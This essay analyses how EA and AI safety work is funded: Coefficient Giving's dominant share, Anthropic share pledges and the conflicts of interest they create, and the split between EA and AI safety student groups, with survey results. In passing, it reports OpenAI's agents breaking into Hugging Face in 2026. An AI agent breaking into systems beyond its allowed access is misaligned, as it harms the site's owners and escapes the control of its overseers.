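| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund started by Habryka | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
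| Manifund | Open platform for fast grants | $6M | $6M |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes all public grants from two broad funds. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied about 74% of the money in the table in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. If Coefficient withdrew, the field would lose more than half its budget, and no other funder on the list could make up the difference.

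The funders are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which began making small grants in 2026. Several of these fortunes depend on AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation can give more when OpenAI is worth more.

People without an employer have often relied on the Long-Term Future Fund, which began at CEA in 2017 and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. It gives away only a few million dollars a year, and the bulletin warns that its payments may be late while it reorganises. A newcomer who needs six months' salary may notice a late payment much more than a change in Coefficient's total giving.

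Coefficient Giving's spending on community building is harder to determine because it comes from more than one budget. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025. If that is part of the $351 million, security and field-building together received about $194 million, so field-building alone received less.

A separate Effective Giving & Careers Fund pays for community building outside AI. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) describes the fund's grantees, which include Giving What We Can, Animal Advocacy Careers and a Dutch fundraising group. The grantees moved about $300 million to charities in 2025, and Coefficient Giving planned to nearly triple the fund's budget for 2026. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy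 boom* (Smith, 2026) that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure", but he didn't give a figure.

### Does global health still get much more?

Zachary Robinson said in November 2026 that global health "gets much more money than AI". He has an interest in showing that EA is about more than AI, since CEA recruits for every cause. The available figures allow a rough test of his statement.

| Spending | 2025 | 2026 |
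|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving on AI safety | $351M | more than $1B expected |
| Coefficient Giving on biosecurity | $65M | more than $150M by September |
| Coefficient Giving on people and farm animals | more than $400M | at least $1B, through GiveWell |
| GiveWell, from all its donors | $418M | about $1B or more expected |

The last two rows overlap, because GiveWell's total includes money from Coefficient.

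Robinson's statement is right about most of EA's history. One estimate put EA's spending on global health at about $400 million in 2021, while Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024. By 2025 the totals were much closer. GiveWell committed $418 million, and Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic, the large AI safety funders with the closest ties to EA, gave about $490 million by the bulletin's count. Global health was probably still ahead, because it also received other grants from Coefficient and donations through national fundraising groups. But some of those donations pass through GiveWell, so adding them all to its total would overstate the lead.

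In 2026, the same three funders expect to give AI safety about $1.45 billion. GiveWell predicts total grants that approach or exceed $1 billion (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Global health would need roughly another $450 million from elsewhere to match AI safety. It might get that much, but it almost certainly won't get "much more" than AI.

In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, as *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains. Without this change, global health would have fallen far behind. To spend the extra money, Coefficient accepted less cost-effective projects. Its threshold for health grants is now a year of healthy life for each $100, about twice the previous cost.

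Coefficient calls this increase a "one-off surge" and doesn't promise to repeat it. It is spending now because it expects far more money later, from its own donors and others, though much of that money depends on "some extremely volatile assets". It also thinks that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. EA's spending on malaria therefore now depends partly on what Coefficient, its largest funder, expects from AI.

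### One grant-maker's judgement

When a few donors supply most of a field's money, their opinions affect many organisations at once, even if they give no orders. If Coefficient's staff doubt a line of research, people who want to pursue it may struggle to get a salary. Students notice which projects are hiring and choose accordingly.

In an anonymous 2023 survey, people invited to a meeting of EA leaders rated how far their organisations' priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The 23 who replied gave an average of 4.4. The average for CEA was 2.1. Respondents thus reported much more deference to Open Philanthropy, which had the money, than to CEA, which people often describe as the centre of the movement.

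The result is modest evidence. The average of 4.4 is only just above the middle of the scale, and about half of those invited didn't answer. Some of the invitees worked at Open Philanthropy. The question also didn't distinguish between organisations that trusted Open Philanthropy's research and those that were afraid of losing their grants. The survey took place less than a year after the FTX Future Fund disappeared, when organisations had few other places to apply for funding.

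Concentration has advantages. Few donors can judge an AI safety proposal, and a specialist team can learn to recognise promising work before anyone else takes it seriously. In his letter, Berger gives the example of MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Berger, who discloses that his wife now works at MATS, counts it among Coefficient's most important grantees.

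A large funder can also act quickly. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to start an institute for mathematicians interested in AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant gives $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than all the other funders in the table gave to the field in 2025. A group of smaller donors could hardly have made such a grant, or would have taken a year to agree on it.

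But a field with one main funder can't grow faster than that funder can assess proposals. Coefficient says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. According to the bulletin, it also finds most of its grantees through its own research, which makes it harder for people its staff have never met to get funding. Fast approval gives fewer people a chance to notice a mistake. Another funder might correct it, but in 2025 the next largest was about a seventh of Coefficient's size.

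Grantees also depend on the preferences of two donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. In June 2024, their foundation, Good Ventures, decided to stop funding several smaller areas. *An update from Good Ventures* says that it would no longer enter new causes by default, and that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grants. That is a small share for the foundation, but an organisation working in one of those areas could lose most of its income.

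Coefficient accepts part of this criticism. In October 2025 it admitted holding "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and urged new funders to "correct our blind spots", as Transformer reports. Berger also warns of a "strategic funder" trap, in which a grant-maker thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He sees merit in funding any project that is cost-effective enough, whatever its strategy, because this keeps a grant-maker open to what its grantees know. But he also wants his staff to set more ambitious goals and take responsibility for whole problems, and he thinks the right balance will differ by area.

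The defence is a convincing case for having a large specialist funder, but not for having that funder supply three-quarters of the money. More funders would help if they made their own decisions. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes one small attempt to broaden the funding, the Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund's grantees can point to its more than 2,000 donors as evidence that they don't answer to one billionaire or to the AI industry. But the fund made only six grants in 2025.

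### Donations from AI company staff

The next large source of money will probably be employees of AI companies. Anthropic is the most important of these companies because many of its early employees had ties to EA and it encouraged them to give. The company matches pledges of shares to charity three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. About half the staff take part.

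For years, these pledges consisted mostly of shares that nobody could easily sell. Anthropic then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and its shares began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The flotation gave the pledged shares a public price and set dates from which people can sell or donate their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the figures, which this table converts to the offer price.

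| Source | Approximate value at $83 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70B | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges | $20B | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $46B | No separate date reported |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112B | Up to a year after the flotation, with some possibly earlier |

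Excluding the co-founders' pledge, the total changes by about $1.6 billion for each dollar the share price rises or falls. That pledge is the largest part of the total and the least certain. Anthropic describes it in its filing as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent, so a co-founder who changes their mind can keep everything they pledged. Employees' donations may take years to reach charities if they first go into donor-advised funds, which set no deadline for donors to make grants.

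It isn't clear how much of this will go to AI safety or EA. Anthropic has not said how its Public Benefit Fund will choose recipients. Outside the fund, the company recently promised $50 million to Bay Area non-profits, and the first recipients included a food bank and a homeless shelter. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Peter Singer calls the wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. The head of a charity that funds research on wild animals expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals.

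The funders in the earlier table expect to give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026. Employees' pledges and the company's match are together worth about $66 billion at the offer price. If donors spent 1% of that on AI safety each year, the field would receive another $660 million, almost twice what Longview expects to give.

New donors might reduce Coefficient's influence or increase it. Someone who has just become rich and works long hours has little time to study charities. Coefficient offers to advise people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and it already has the staff. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had "basically no idea" how large it would become. If thousands of employees gave through Coefficient, the field would have more donors but no more people deciding where the money goes.

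### The conflict of interest

Donations from Anthropic employees create a conflict of interest when they go to non-profits that test the company's models, review its safety claims or advise governments on how to regulate it. A donation to a malaria charity creates no obvious conflict, because the charity doesn't judge Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version of the policy, has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

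*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, alludes in its title to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. The post argues that EA persuaded people to work on AI, some of them became rich at AI companies, and their money is now returning to the organisations that oversee those companies. Nobody planned this, and nobody has to act in bad faith for it to be a problem. Donors will prefer groups whose work fits their view of AI safety, and few people at Anthropic are likely to fund a campaign to shut it down. The post compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, the institute can no longer easily say that a drug doesn't work.

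This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. The post is also unusual in making predictions. It forecasts that money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits within five years, and that groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than others. The first prediction could easily come true. If other funding stayed at its 2026 level, donors would need to give about $1.2 billion a year to pass 40%, which is less than 2% of the employees' pledges and match.

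But reaching 40% wouldn't prove that donors had influenced anyone's findings. The prediction about groups that want binding limits is a better test, though such groups might grow slowly because other donors dislike their plans. The post also predicts slow growth at METR, the model-testing non-profit, but that would be weak evidence because METR turns down some of this money.

METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it had usually been stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy from the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI on donations from AI company employees. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses such donations.

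An evaluator that refuses gifts from Anthropic staff may still receive their money indirectly if it accepts a grant from a fund to which hundreds of them contribute. The evaluator can then keep its independence only if the fund tells it where the money came from or holds the staff's donations separately.

Some people at Anthropic think the benefits are worth the risk. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, an employee who owns shares wrote that the shares didn't affect their decisions "that much" and that directing the money to good ends was worth it. Another commenter thought that people who assess risk at an AI company ideally shouldn't own shares in it, because their work can affect its value. The employee had considered irrevocably pledging all the shares to charity, which would remove the hope of personal profit but still leave them more to give away if Anthropic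 did well. The same applies to Moskovitz and Tuna, who moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid gaining from it personally.

So far, critics of Anthropic are still speaking up. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety joined a public statement that accused the company of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Most Anthropic employees could not yet sell or donate the bulk of their shares, so the statement is weak evidence of how non-profits will behave once the money arrives.

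Donors can make oversight unstable even if they never try to influence anyone. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Stan cites Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025.

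This dependence is partly useful. If AI progress stalls, share prices will probably fall, but there will also be less danger to study. It would be worse if Anthropic lost its customers to a more careless competitor. Its shares would then fall while the danger grew, and AI safety groups would have to cut staff when they were most needed. Malaria charities that had expanded expecting the same money would also have to cut back.

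## Separate student groups on the same campuses

EA and AI safety student groups have separated further than the two communities' funders, conferences or forums. Some universities, including Harvard, MIT and Stanford, have had both an EA group and an AI safety group recruiting from the same students. These campuses come closest to allowing a comparison of joint and separate recruitment. A separate AI safety group helps the field grow if it attracts people who would never have joined an EA group. If most of its members would have joined the EA group anyway, AI safety gains little and EA loses members.

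### What each group does in a term

An EA group's main activity is an introductory fellowship, a course of reading and discussion lasting several weeks. It teaches members to pay attention to scale and trade-offs, count everyone's interests and change their minds when they should, but leaves the choice of cause to them. Organisers then talk one to one with the keenest members, help them find opportunities and encourage them to go to EA conferences. Each year, CEA wants a strong group to have at least 50 students finish the fellowship, 15 to 20 members attend a conference, and eight or more become highly engaged and take significant action, according to *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* (Pijpers, McCurdy and Dial, 2024).

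AI safety groups run a similar course on a narrower subject. Organisers of 13 of these groups pooled their experience when there were about 70 in the world. Most thought BlueDot's courses were a good basis for their own and that about seven weeks was the right length. They voted nine to two for accepting fewer than half of applicants. Some groups took only students in their third year or above who had already studied machine learning, while others let in almost anyone. But the organisers voted nine to three against choosing talent over motivation, which would mean turning away a keen student with no technical training.

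Nearly all of them thought advertising should openly mention catastrophic risks, though eight voted against being as truthful as possible if that meant sounding gloomy. The groups that had tried running their own research projects had mixed results at best, so organisers preferred to send members to outside programmes such as MATS and Kairos's mentored research programme, SPAR.

Because of this selectivity, the number of applications is a poor guide to how many people a group teaches. A group that accepts 50 of 200 applicants teaches as many students as one that accepts all 50 of its applicants.

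### The 2023 comparison

Kuhan Jeyapragasan compared the two kinds of group in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building. Jeyapragasan had run Stanford's EA group, then helped to set up MIT's AI safety group and worked on programmes for Harvard's. At MIT, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after a similar amount of outreach, and the ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or done significant research took part in AI safety programmes, but very few such students took part in EA ones. Jeyapragasan saw roughly the same pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios.

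The narrower subject seemed to help. Students who like machine learning have an obvious reason to come, and graduate students and professors have something to contribute. Organisers also have to learn about AI, which prepares them to work on it later. Jeyapragasan thought many people who already worked full-time on preventing an AI catastrophe were not mainly motivated by impartial altruism. If so, a course on altruism is an indirect way to find more of them. The FTX scandal explained less of the difference than one might expect, because most students saw it as a story about cryptocurrency.

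The five-to-one difference comes from a single year at a university known for engineering, and the post doesn't give the numbers behind it. Experiences of recruiting graduate students differed, with the organisers of the 13 groups very confident that it was hard. Jeyapragasan also assumed that reducing the risk from AI was probably the best way to do good, a standard that gives an EA group no credit for a member who goes to work on malaria.

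Jeyapragasan also had doubts about AI safety groups. They were too new to show whether early enthusiasm leads to careers, and in Jeyapragasan's experience they emphasized careful reasoning less than EA groups did. Many of the people Jeyapragasan expected to have the most impact had joined EA first and switched to AI later, and would not have started by joining an AI safety group. The post concluded that extra money and effort should go to AI safety groups, but that EA groups should continue.

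In the comments, someone from Carnegie Mellon reported strong interest in AI safety there and little overlap between attendees of AI safety events and attendees of EA events. This is weak evidence that the groups weren't competing for members. Another commenter knew recent graduates who were interested in AI safety but were also applying for jobs in AI capabilities.

A third commenter thought that university AI safety groups rarely get anyone newly interested in AI, and that EA groups might do so more often. This could cancel out the AI safety groups' lead in applications. If each EA applicant were five times as likely as an AI safety applicant to change career because of the group, both groups would add the same number of people to the field.

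### The case for EA groups

Jessica McCurdy of CEA wrote *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023), a companion piece for student organisers who were unsure which kind of group to run. McCurdy was unsure too, and thought both kinds could be very valuable. But EA groups had a long record, while the successful AI safety groups were about a year old. Those AI safety groups were also at top universities and had exceptional organisers and a lot of money, so other campuses might not be able to copy them.

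McCurdy also thought organisers should choose the kind of group they would run best, because an excellent EA group might send more people into AI safety than a mediocre AI safety group. The former president of Columbia's EA group wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that every highly engaged EA they knew had converged on AI safety. McCurdy expected EA groups to be a good source of careful thinkers to run AI safety groups, and to remain useful if some other problem turned out to matter more.

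The companion piece warned that AI safety groups might crowd out EA groups unless somebody worked to prevent it. EA groups had earlier crowded out almost all of the separate university groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

Another member of CEA's staff argued that the two kinds of group attract different people. Some talented students want to know how to do the most good but wouldn't come to a meeting about AI, while others would come to the AI meeting but not the one about doing good. If all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other might become irrelevant or disappear. The staff member also thought work on the most pressing problems could go better if EAs were a large faction but not an overwhelming majority, which they saw as a side benefit of AI safety groups rather than their reason for wanting them.

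CEA has an interest in this argument, since supporting EA groups is part of its job. The worry that AI safety groups would not last or spread now looks too pessimistic, though the warning about crowding out has held up better. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) count 37 AI safety groups among the top 100 American universities, and still rank the MIT and Harvard groups among the field's strongest sources of talent. They are recruiting founders for new groups, so they have reason to praise existing ones. But Georgia Tech's group has also had success. It placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, though Khire, yix and colleagues call that year an outlier in their *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*.

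### Group numbers since 2024

CEA has published counts for the EA groups it supports. A pilot programme gives extra help to groups at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. The other groups get lighter support. For some rows, CEA's post gives higher growth rates than its own counts imply, so the last column shows rates calculated from the counts.

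| EA groups supported by CEA | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at introductory events, pilot groups | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Attendees at introductory events, other groups | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| Fellowship graduates, pilot groups | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Fellowship graduates, other groups | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Highly engaged members, pilot groups | 36 | 84 | +133% |
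| Highly engaged members, other groups | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |

The pilot groups grew fastest, but they started from a low base and had a lot of help. CEA began mentoring their organisers in July 2024, earlier than in its ordinary programme, and held a planning retreat for them. *Building sustainable momentum*, by Zachary Robinson and CEA's chief of staff, also reports that CEA revived several pilot groups in 2025, including Stanford's. If the pilot still covered ten universities, the groups averaged about 24 fellowship graduates each, less than half of CEA's target, and about eight highly engaged members each, close to the target, though CEA may have defined "highly engaged" differently for the two figures.

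The other groups had many more people at introductory events but few extra graduates. CEA accepted 63 groups into its ordinary mentoring programme in spring 2024 and 66 that autumn, according to its review of 2023/24. Without the number for 2025, it is unclear whether a typical group grew or CEA supported more groups.

The available figures for AI safety groups mostly count organisers. Kairos says that its support programme, Pathfinder, has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Growth since 2024 has been smaller, because Kairos accepted 35 organisers from 31 groups that year in its first round as an independent organisation. Pathfinder also replaced Open Philanthropy's funding programme for organisers (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*), so some of its members were probably already running groups. Still, Kairos now supports about as many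 organisers as the 97 that CEA's ordinary programme accepted in autumn 2024.

More people have also been applying to research programmes. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says the number of strong applications rose less quickly. Many applicants said recent news about AI had prompted their interest, which suggests AI safety groups would have grown somewhat even if EA groups had never existed.

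James Herbert of EA Netherlands estimated, in the comments on *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* by Leong (2024), that 291 people in the Netherlands finished a university group's introductory EA fellowship in 2022 and 212 in 2023. Organisers were telling him that students had far less interest in EA programmes but a lot of interest in AI safety ones.

National course completions then rose from about 200 in 2024 to about 250 in 2025, as Herbert and mariekedev (2026) report in *EA Netherlands*. All of the increase came from EA Netherlands' own course, which it had begun to advertise heavily on social media and which grew from 36 completions to 87. Local groups and CEA's online course together had about 160 completions in both years. The growth came from paid advertising to a mainly professional audience, and Dutch student groups may not have recovered at all.

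### Are AI safety groups displacing EA groups?

In 2025 MacAskill wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campus. He admitted he didn't know the details of local groups, but thought universities should have both where possible, with some shared events. The best objection he had heard was that AI safety was booming, and a campus with only an EA group would miss its chance to benefit from the boom.

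His remark fits the evidence for 2023 and 2024 fairly well. Dutch completions fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2023 while interest in AI safety grew, and most of CEA's programmes shrank moderately over the two years.

By 2025 it was too pessimistic about the groups that CEA supports, which grew while AI safety groups were growing too. The pilot groups grew fastest, and most of them are on campuses that also have AI safety groups. AI safety groups also can't be displacing EA groups everywhere. If only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, the other 63 have no such group for EA members to leave for.

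CEA's figures probably make EA groups look healthier than they are, because they leave out groups that closed and stopped applying for support. If AI safety groups had caused some EA groups to close, the table wouldn't show it. The pilot's figures show that an EA group can grow beside an AI safety group when CEA puts staff time into it, but they are little guide to how a group does when its organisers have only a few hours a week and a small budget.

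AI safety groups may take organisers from EA groups more often than they take members. A student group depends on two or three people, and its best organiser can seldom run a second group as well. Jeyapragasan, for example, went from Stanford's EA group to AI safety groups in Massachusetts. CEA remembers Stanford's EA group of 2020 as a standout, but was reviving it by 2025. Its later organisers may have left for AI safety, or they may have graduated without finding successors, which CEA says is a regular problem for student groups. McCurdy's warning is realistic on a campus with one able organiser and two possible groups, even if hundreds of students would happily attend both.

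### What the comparison leaves out

EA groups had problems besides FTX while AI safety groups were spreading. In late 2023 CEA stopped guaranteeing stipends to organisers of new EA groups. Leong attributed much of the decline in Sydney to students spending less time on campus after the pandemic. Some EA groups would have shrunk even if nobody had founded an AI safety group.

Many of the AI safety groups that compete with EA groups began as their offshoots. A marketing professional became interested in AI safety after taking EA Netherlands' introductory course, then helped revive an AI safety group in Amsterdam. Anyone who joins that group counts as a recruit to AI safety, though the group might not exist without the EA course. If EA groups closed, AI safety groups could have fewer organisers a few years later.

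Attending a student group also does not mean that someone will go on to a related career. Kairos has traced about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, but this total covers SPAR and other programmes as well as student groups. CEA has only recently hired someone to measure effects on careers and donations. Even a complete list of alumni jobs would not show how many alumni would have taken those jobs anyway.

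Better data could at least separate displacement from growth. Researchers would need several years of attendance figures for both kinds of group and the date each AI safety group began. They could then compare EA groups on campuses that gained an AI safety group with EA groups on similar campuses that didn't. This table uses invented numbers.

| Average EA group | Fellowship graduates before | Two years later | Change |
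|---|---|---|---|
| Campus that gained an AI safety group | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Similar campus that did not | 30 | 26 | −4 |

The first row shows the EA group losing ten graduates, but EA groups elsewhere lost four over the same period, so the new AI safety group probably accounts for about six of the ten. If the AI safety group taught 40 students, about 34 of them were people the EA group would not have taught. Some of those 34 might have found AI safety without any group, so this figure would measure growth in student membership, not in the field's workforce.

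Comparisons like this can mislead if AI safety groups start where interest in EA is already falling. Chin and Rodskog list 36 American universities and colleges where they want to find founders, and hope to start groups from autumn 2026. They could avoid the problem by choosing at random which campuses to approach first. The early and late campuses would then be alike on average, so any later difference between their EA groups would be good evidence about displacement. One campus on the list, the University of Pennsylvania, is also in CEA's pilot, so CEA should already have several terms of figures from before an AI safety group arrives.

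Both kinds of group could also ask newcomers whether they had joined or considered joining the other kind, and contact them again two or three years later, including those who stopped coming. They could ask organisers what they ran before and what they would be running otherwise. CEA and Kairos each have access to about half of the groups. The CEA staff member who defended EA groups in 2023 suggested that the two sides coordinate their data collection, but they don't seem to have published joint figures.

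## Forms of separation and what leaders and researchers said about them

Separation between EA and AI safety is a matter of degree. A campus may have a separate group for each, but one donor may fund both and their members may meet at the same conference. In the discussion of *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one contributor thought AI safety was now big enough that it "should have its own movement, separate from EA". Someone could act on that by changing a name, finding new donors or persuading people to stop going to EA Global.

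### Six forms of separation

The table lists six forms of separation. The examples, some real and some invented, show that each can happen without the others.

| Form | What changes | Example in which something else stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Name | An organisation or event stops using EA's name, or never takes it | CEA runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field |
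| Content of outreach | Courses and talks explain AI risk without teaching EA ideas | A funder with roots in EA pays for an AI safety course that never mentions EA |
| Local groups | Each community has its own groups and organisers | Open Philanthropy funded both kinds of student group from 2022 to 2024 |
| Events and offices | Each community has its own conferences and desks | A researcher works in an AI safety office and recruits at EA Global |
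| Funding | Donors without ties to EA pay for AI safety | A civil servant on a government salary goes to EA Global to meet researchers |
| Membership | People leave EA or never join it | A researcher drops the EA label but still gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities |

These changes differ in difficulty. An organisation can choose a new name in a few weeks, and an organiser can rewrite a reading list over the summer. Replacing Coefficient Giving's money would take far longer. People decide for themselves whether they belong, so CEA could rename all its programmes and still have the same people attending them.

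People can also leave EA while their employer, office and funder stay the same. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, is about people who are "rebranding themselves to AI safety". The post concedes that many of them are not making a mistake, since the EA label can make it harder to build broad alliances.

### What EA's leaders wanted in 2023

About 40 of EA's decision-makers attended the Meta Coordination Forum in September 2023. CEA's *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) stresses that the meeting had no power to make decisions for EA and that attendees were free to ignore one another's advice. A month earlier, CEA had surveyed the 45 people it invited, and 41 replied. The guest list included MacAskill, Habryka, Berger and Robinson, who was not yet running CEA.

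Invitees rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral. The last column gives the standard deviation, which is larger when answers are more spread out.

| Statement, shortened | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 | 1.2 |
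| Most AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas and assumptions | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| "We" should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Cause-specific conferences should replace all three yearly EA Globals | 3.1 | 1.6 |

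The two statements about outreach describe an uneven separation. If organisers followed both, students in EA groups would hear about AI safety, but students in AI safety groups would hear little about EA. People would keep moving from EA into AI safety, and few would move the other way. That would suit leaders who see EA partly as a source of recruits for AI safety, but it would be less useful to those who want EA to grow for its own sake.

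On average, the invitees thought 47% of EA's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI. This is compatible with their support for separate outreach, because a donor can fund a field without branding it as EA. Some commented that the field should not require EA assumptions, and that EA's view of AI safety was too narrow and left out some obviously good work, which suggests that they saw separation as a way to help AI safety.

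Other comments were more cautious. One person thought that EA should take responsibility for its history, including FTX, and did not want people to move to AI safety for bad reasons. Two were concerned about CEA doing AI safety work at all. Several wanted organisations to say clearly whether they were promoting EA principles or AI safety.

Leaders gave a low score to replacing every EA Global with cause-specific conferences, but they could still have supported some cause-specific events. In a discussion earlier in 2023, eight senior people from Open Philanthropy, CEA, 80,000 Hours and Oxford all favoured turning one of the three yearly conferences into an event on existential risk or AI, mainly as an experiment. Only three wanted all of CEA's conferences to be cause-specific.

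Many of the invitees ran or funded organisations that build EA. They would lose little if an AI safety group stopped mentioning EA, but could lose a lot if EA Global closed. Their answers are consistent with that interest, and also with a sincere belief that people working on different causes benefit from meeting. The averages can't show which mattered more.

### What AI safety researchers wanted

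CEA staff also wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Redwood and Open Philanthropy. Justen, Base and Li reported the answers of the 19 who replied, all of whom were worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The staff asked about the following one to two years, which have now passed.

A majority of respondents agreed that most EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. A majority also wanted separate student groups at the top 20 universities. Respondents were uncertain about separate groups at the top 100 universities, and about separate AI safety offices in cities with many EAs. They disagreed over whether AI safety should adopt EA principles, and over whether EA's community builders should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas.

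Most of them thought that contact with EA tends to improve people's AI safety work, so they objected to the brand rather than to EA's ideas. Favourable and unfavourable impressions of how colleagues outside EA saw it were about equally common. An organisation that wants to work with all of those colleagues has a good reason to leave EA out of its name. When asked how CEA and 80,000 Hours could help, two respondents were happy with what these organisations were doing, provided they didn't link AI safety too strongly with EA. Another thought the two organisations weren't well placed to help.

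The experts' answers varied most on money and talent. CEA asked them what share of EA's resources should go to AI safety, assuming the current share was 30%. Answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. One person favored more than 30% and said 50% seemed reasonable. Another suggested 25% because they were not excited by how the field was using its latest resources. A third could imagine anything from "somewhat less than at present" to "everything", so the range reflects individual uncertainty as well as disagreement. Two respondents worried that the EA and AI safety brands would become more closely associated if EA put nearly everything into AI.

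Justen and colleagues also compared 11 people who worked on governance with 11 who did technical work, counting three people in both groups. The governance group felt most strongly that AI safety needed many more people from outside EA, and agreed with this much more than the technical group did. The technical group felt most strongly that EA outreach should include AI safety. This difference makes sense, since policy work depends on officials and politicians who mostly have no connection to EA. But with such small groups, a few unusual answers could have produced it, and Justen and colleagues warn that it may mean little.

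### Why leaving out EA's name was easier to agree on

People can support AI safety outreach that leaves out EA for opposite reasons. Someone devoted to EA may expect a course about AI to attract more engineers than one about altruism, while someone who dislikes EA may think its ideas have no place in the course. Both would agree with the statement about outreach, but they would probably disagree about whether EA principles should be central to the field.

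The wording of the statement about principles may have added to the disagreement. CEA's example of a principle was scope sensitivity, the idea that saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten. Aldred (2025) put similar statements to EA Forum users in *Community Polls for the Community*. One user thought people in AI safety should adopt such principles but disagreed with the statement because they thought trying to spread the principles would not be worthwhile. Some of the leaders who gave low scores may have had the same view.

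A second office needs rent and staff all year, whereas a second student group needs only a couple of organisers and a room one evening a week. In a city with 30 interested people, two offices might both be half empty. Limited numbers may also explain why the experts were surer about separate groups at 20 universities than at 100. Harvard has enough keen students for two groups, but a smaller university may struggle to find organisers for one.

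A more serious weakness of the surveys is that CEA chose whom to ask. Non-response hardly matters in the leaders' survey, because 91% of those invited replied, but their answers describe only the people on CEA's list. Justen and colleagues advise readers to treat the other results as the views of "AI safety experts who are well-known to experienced CEA employees". Only 19 of the 54 experts CEA contacted (35%) replied, so a majority of respondents can be as few as ten people, less than a fifth of those contacted.

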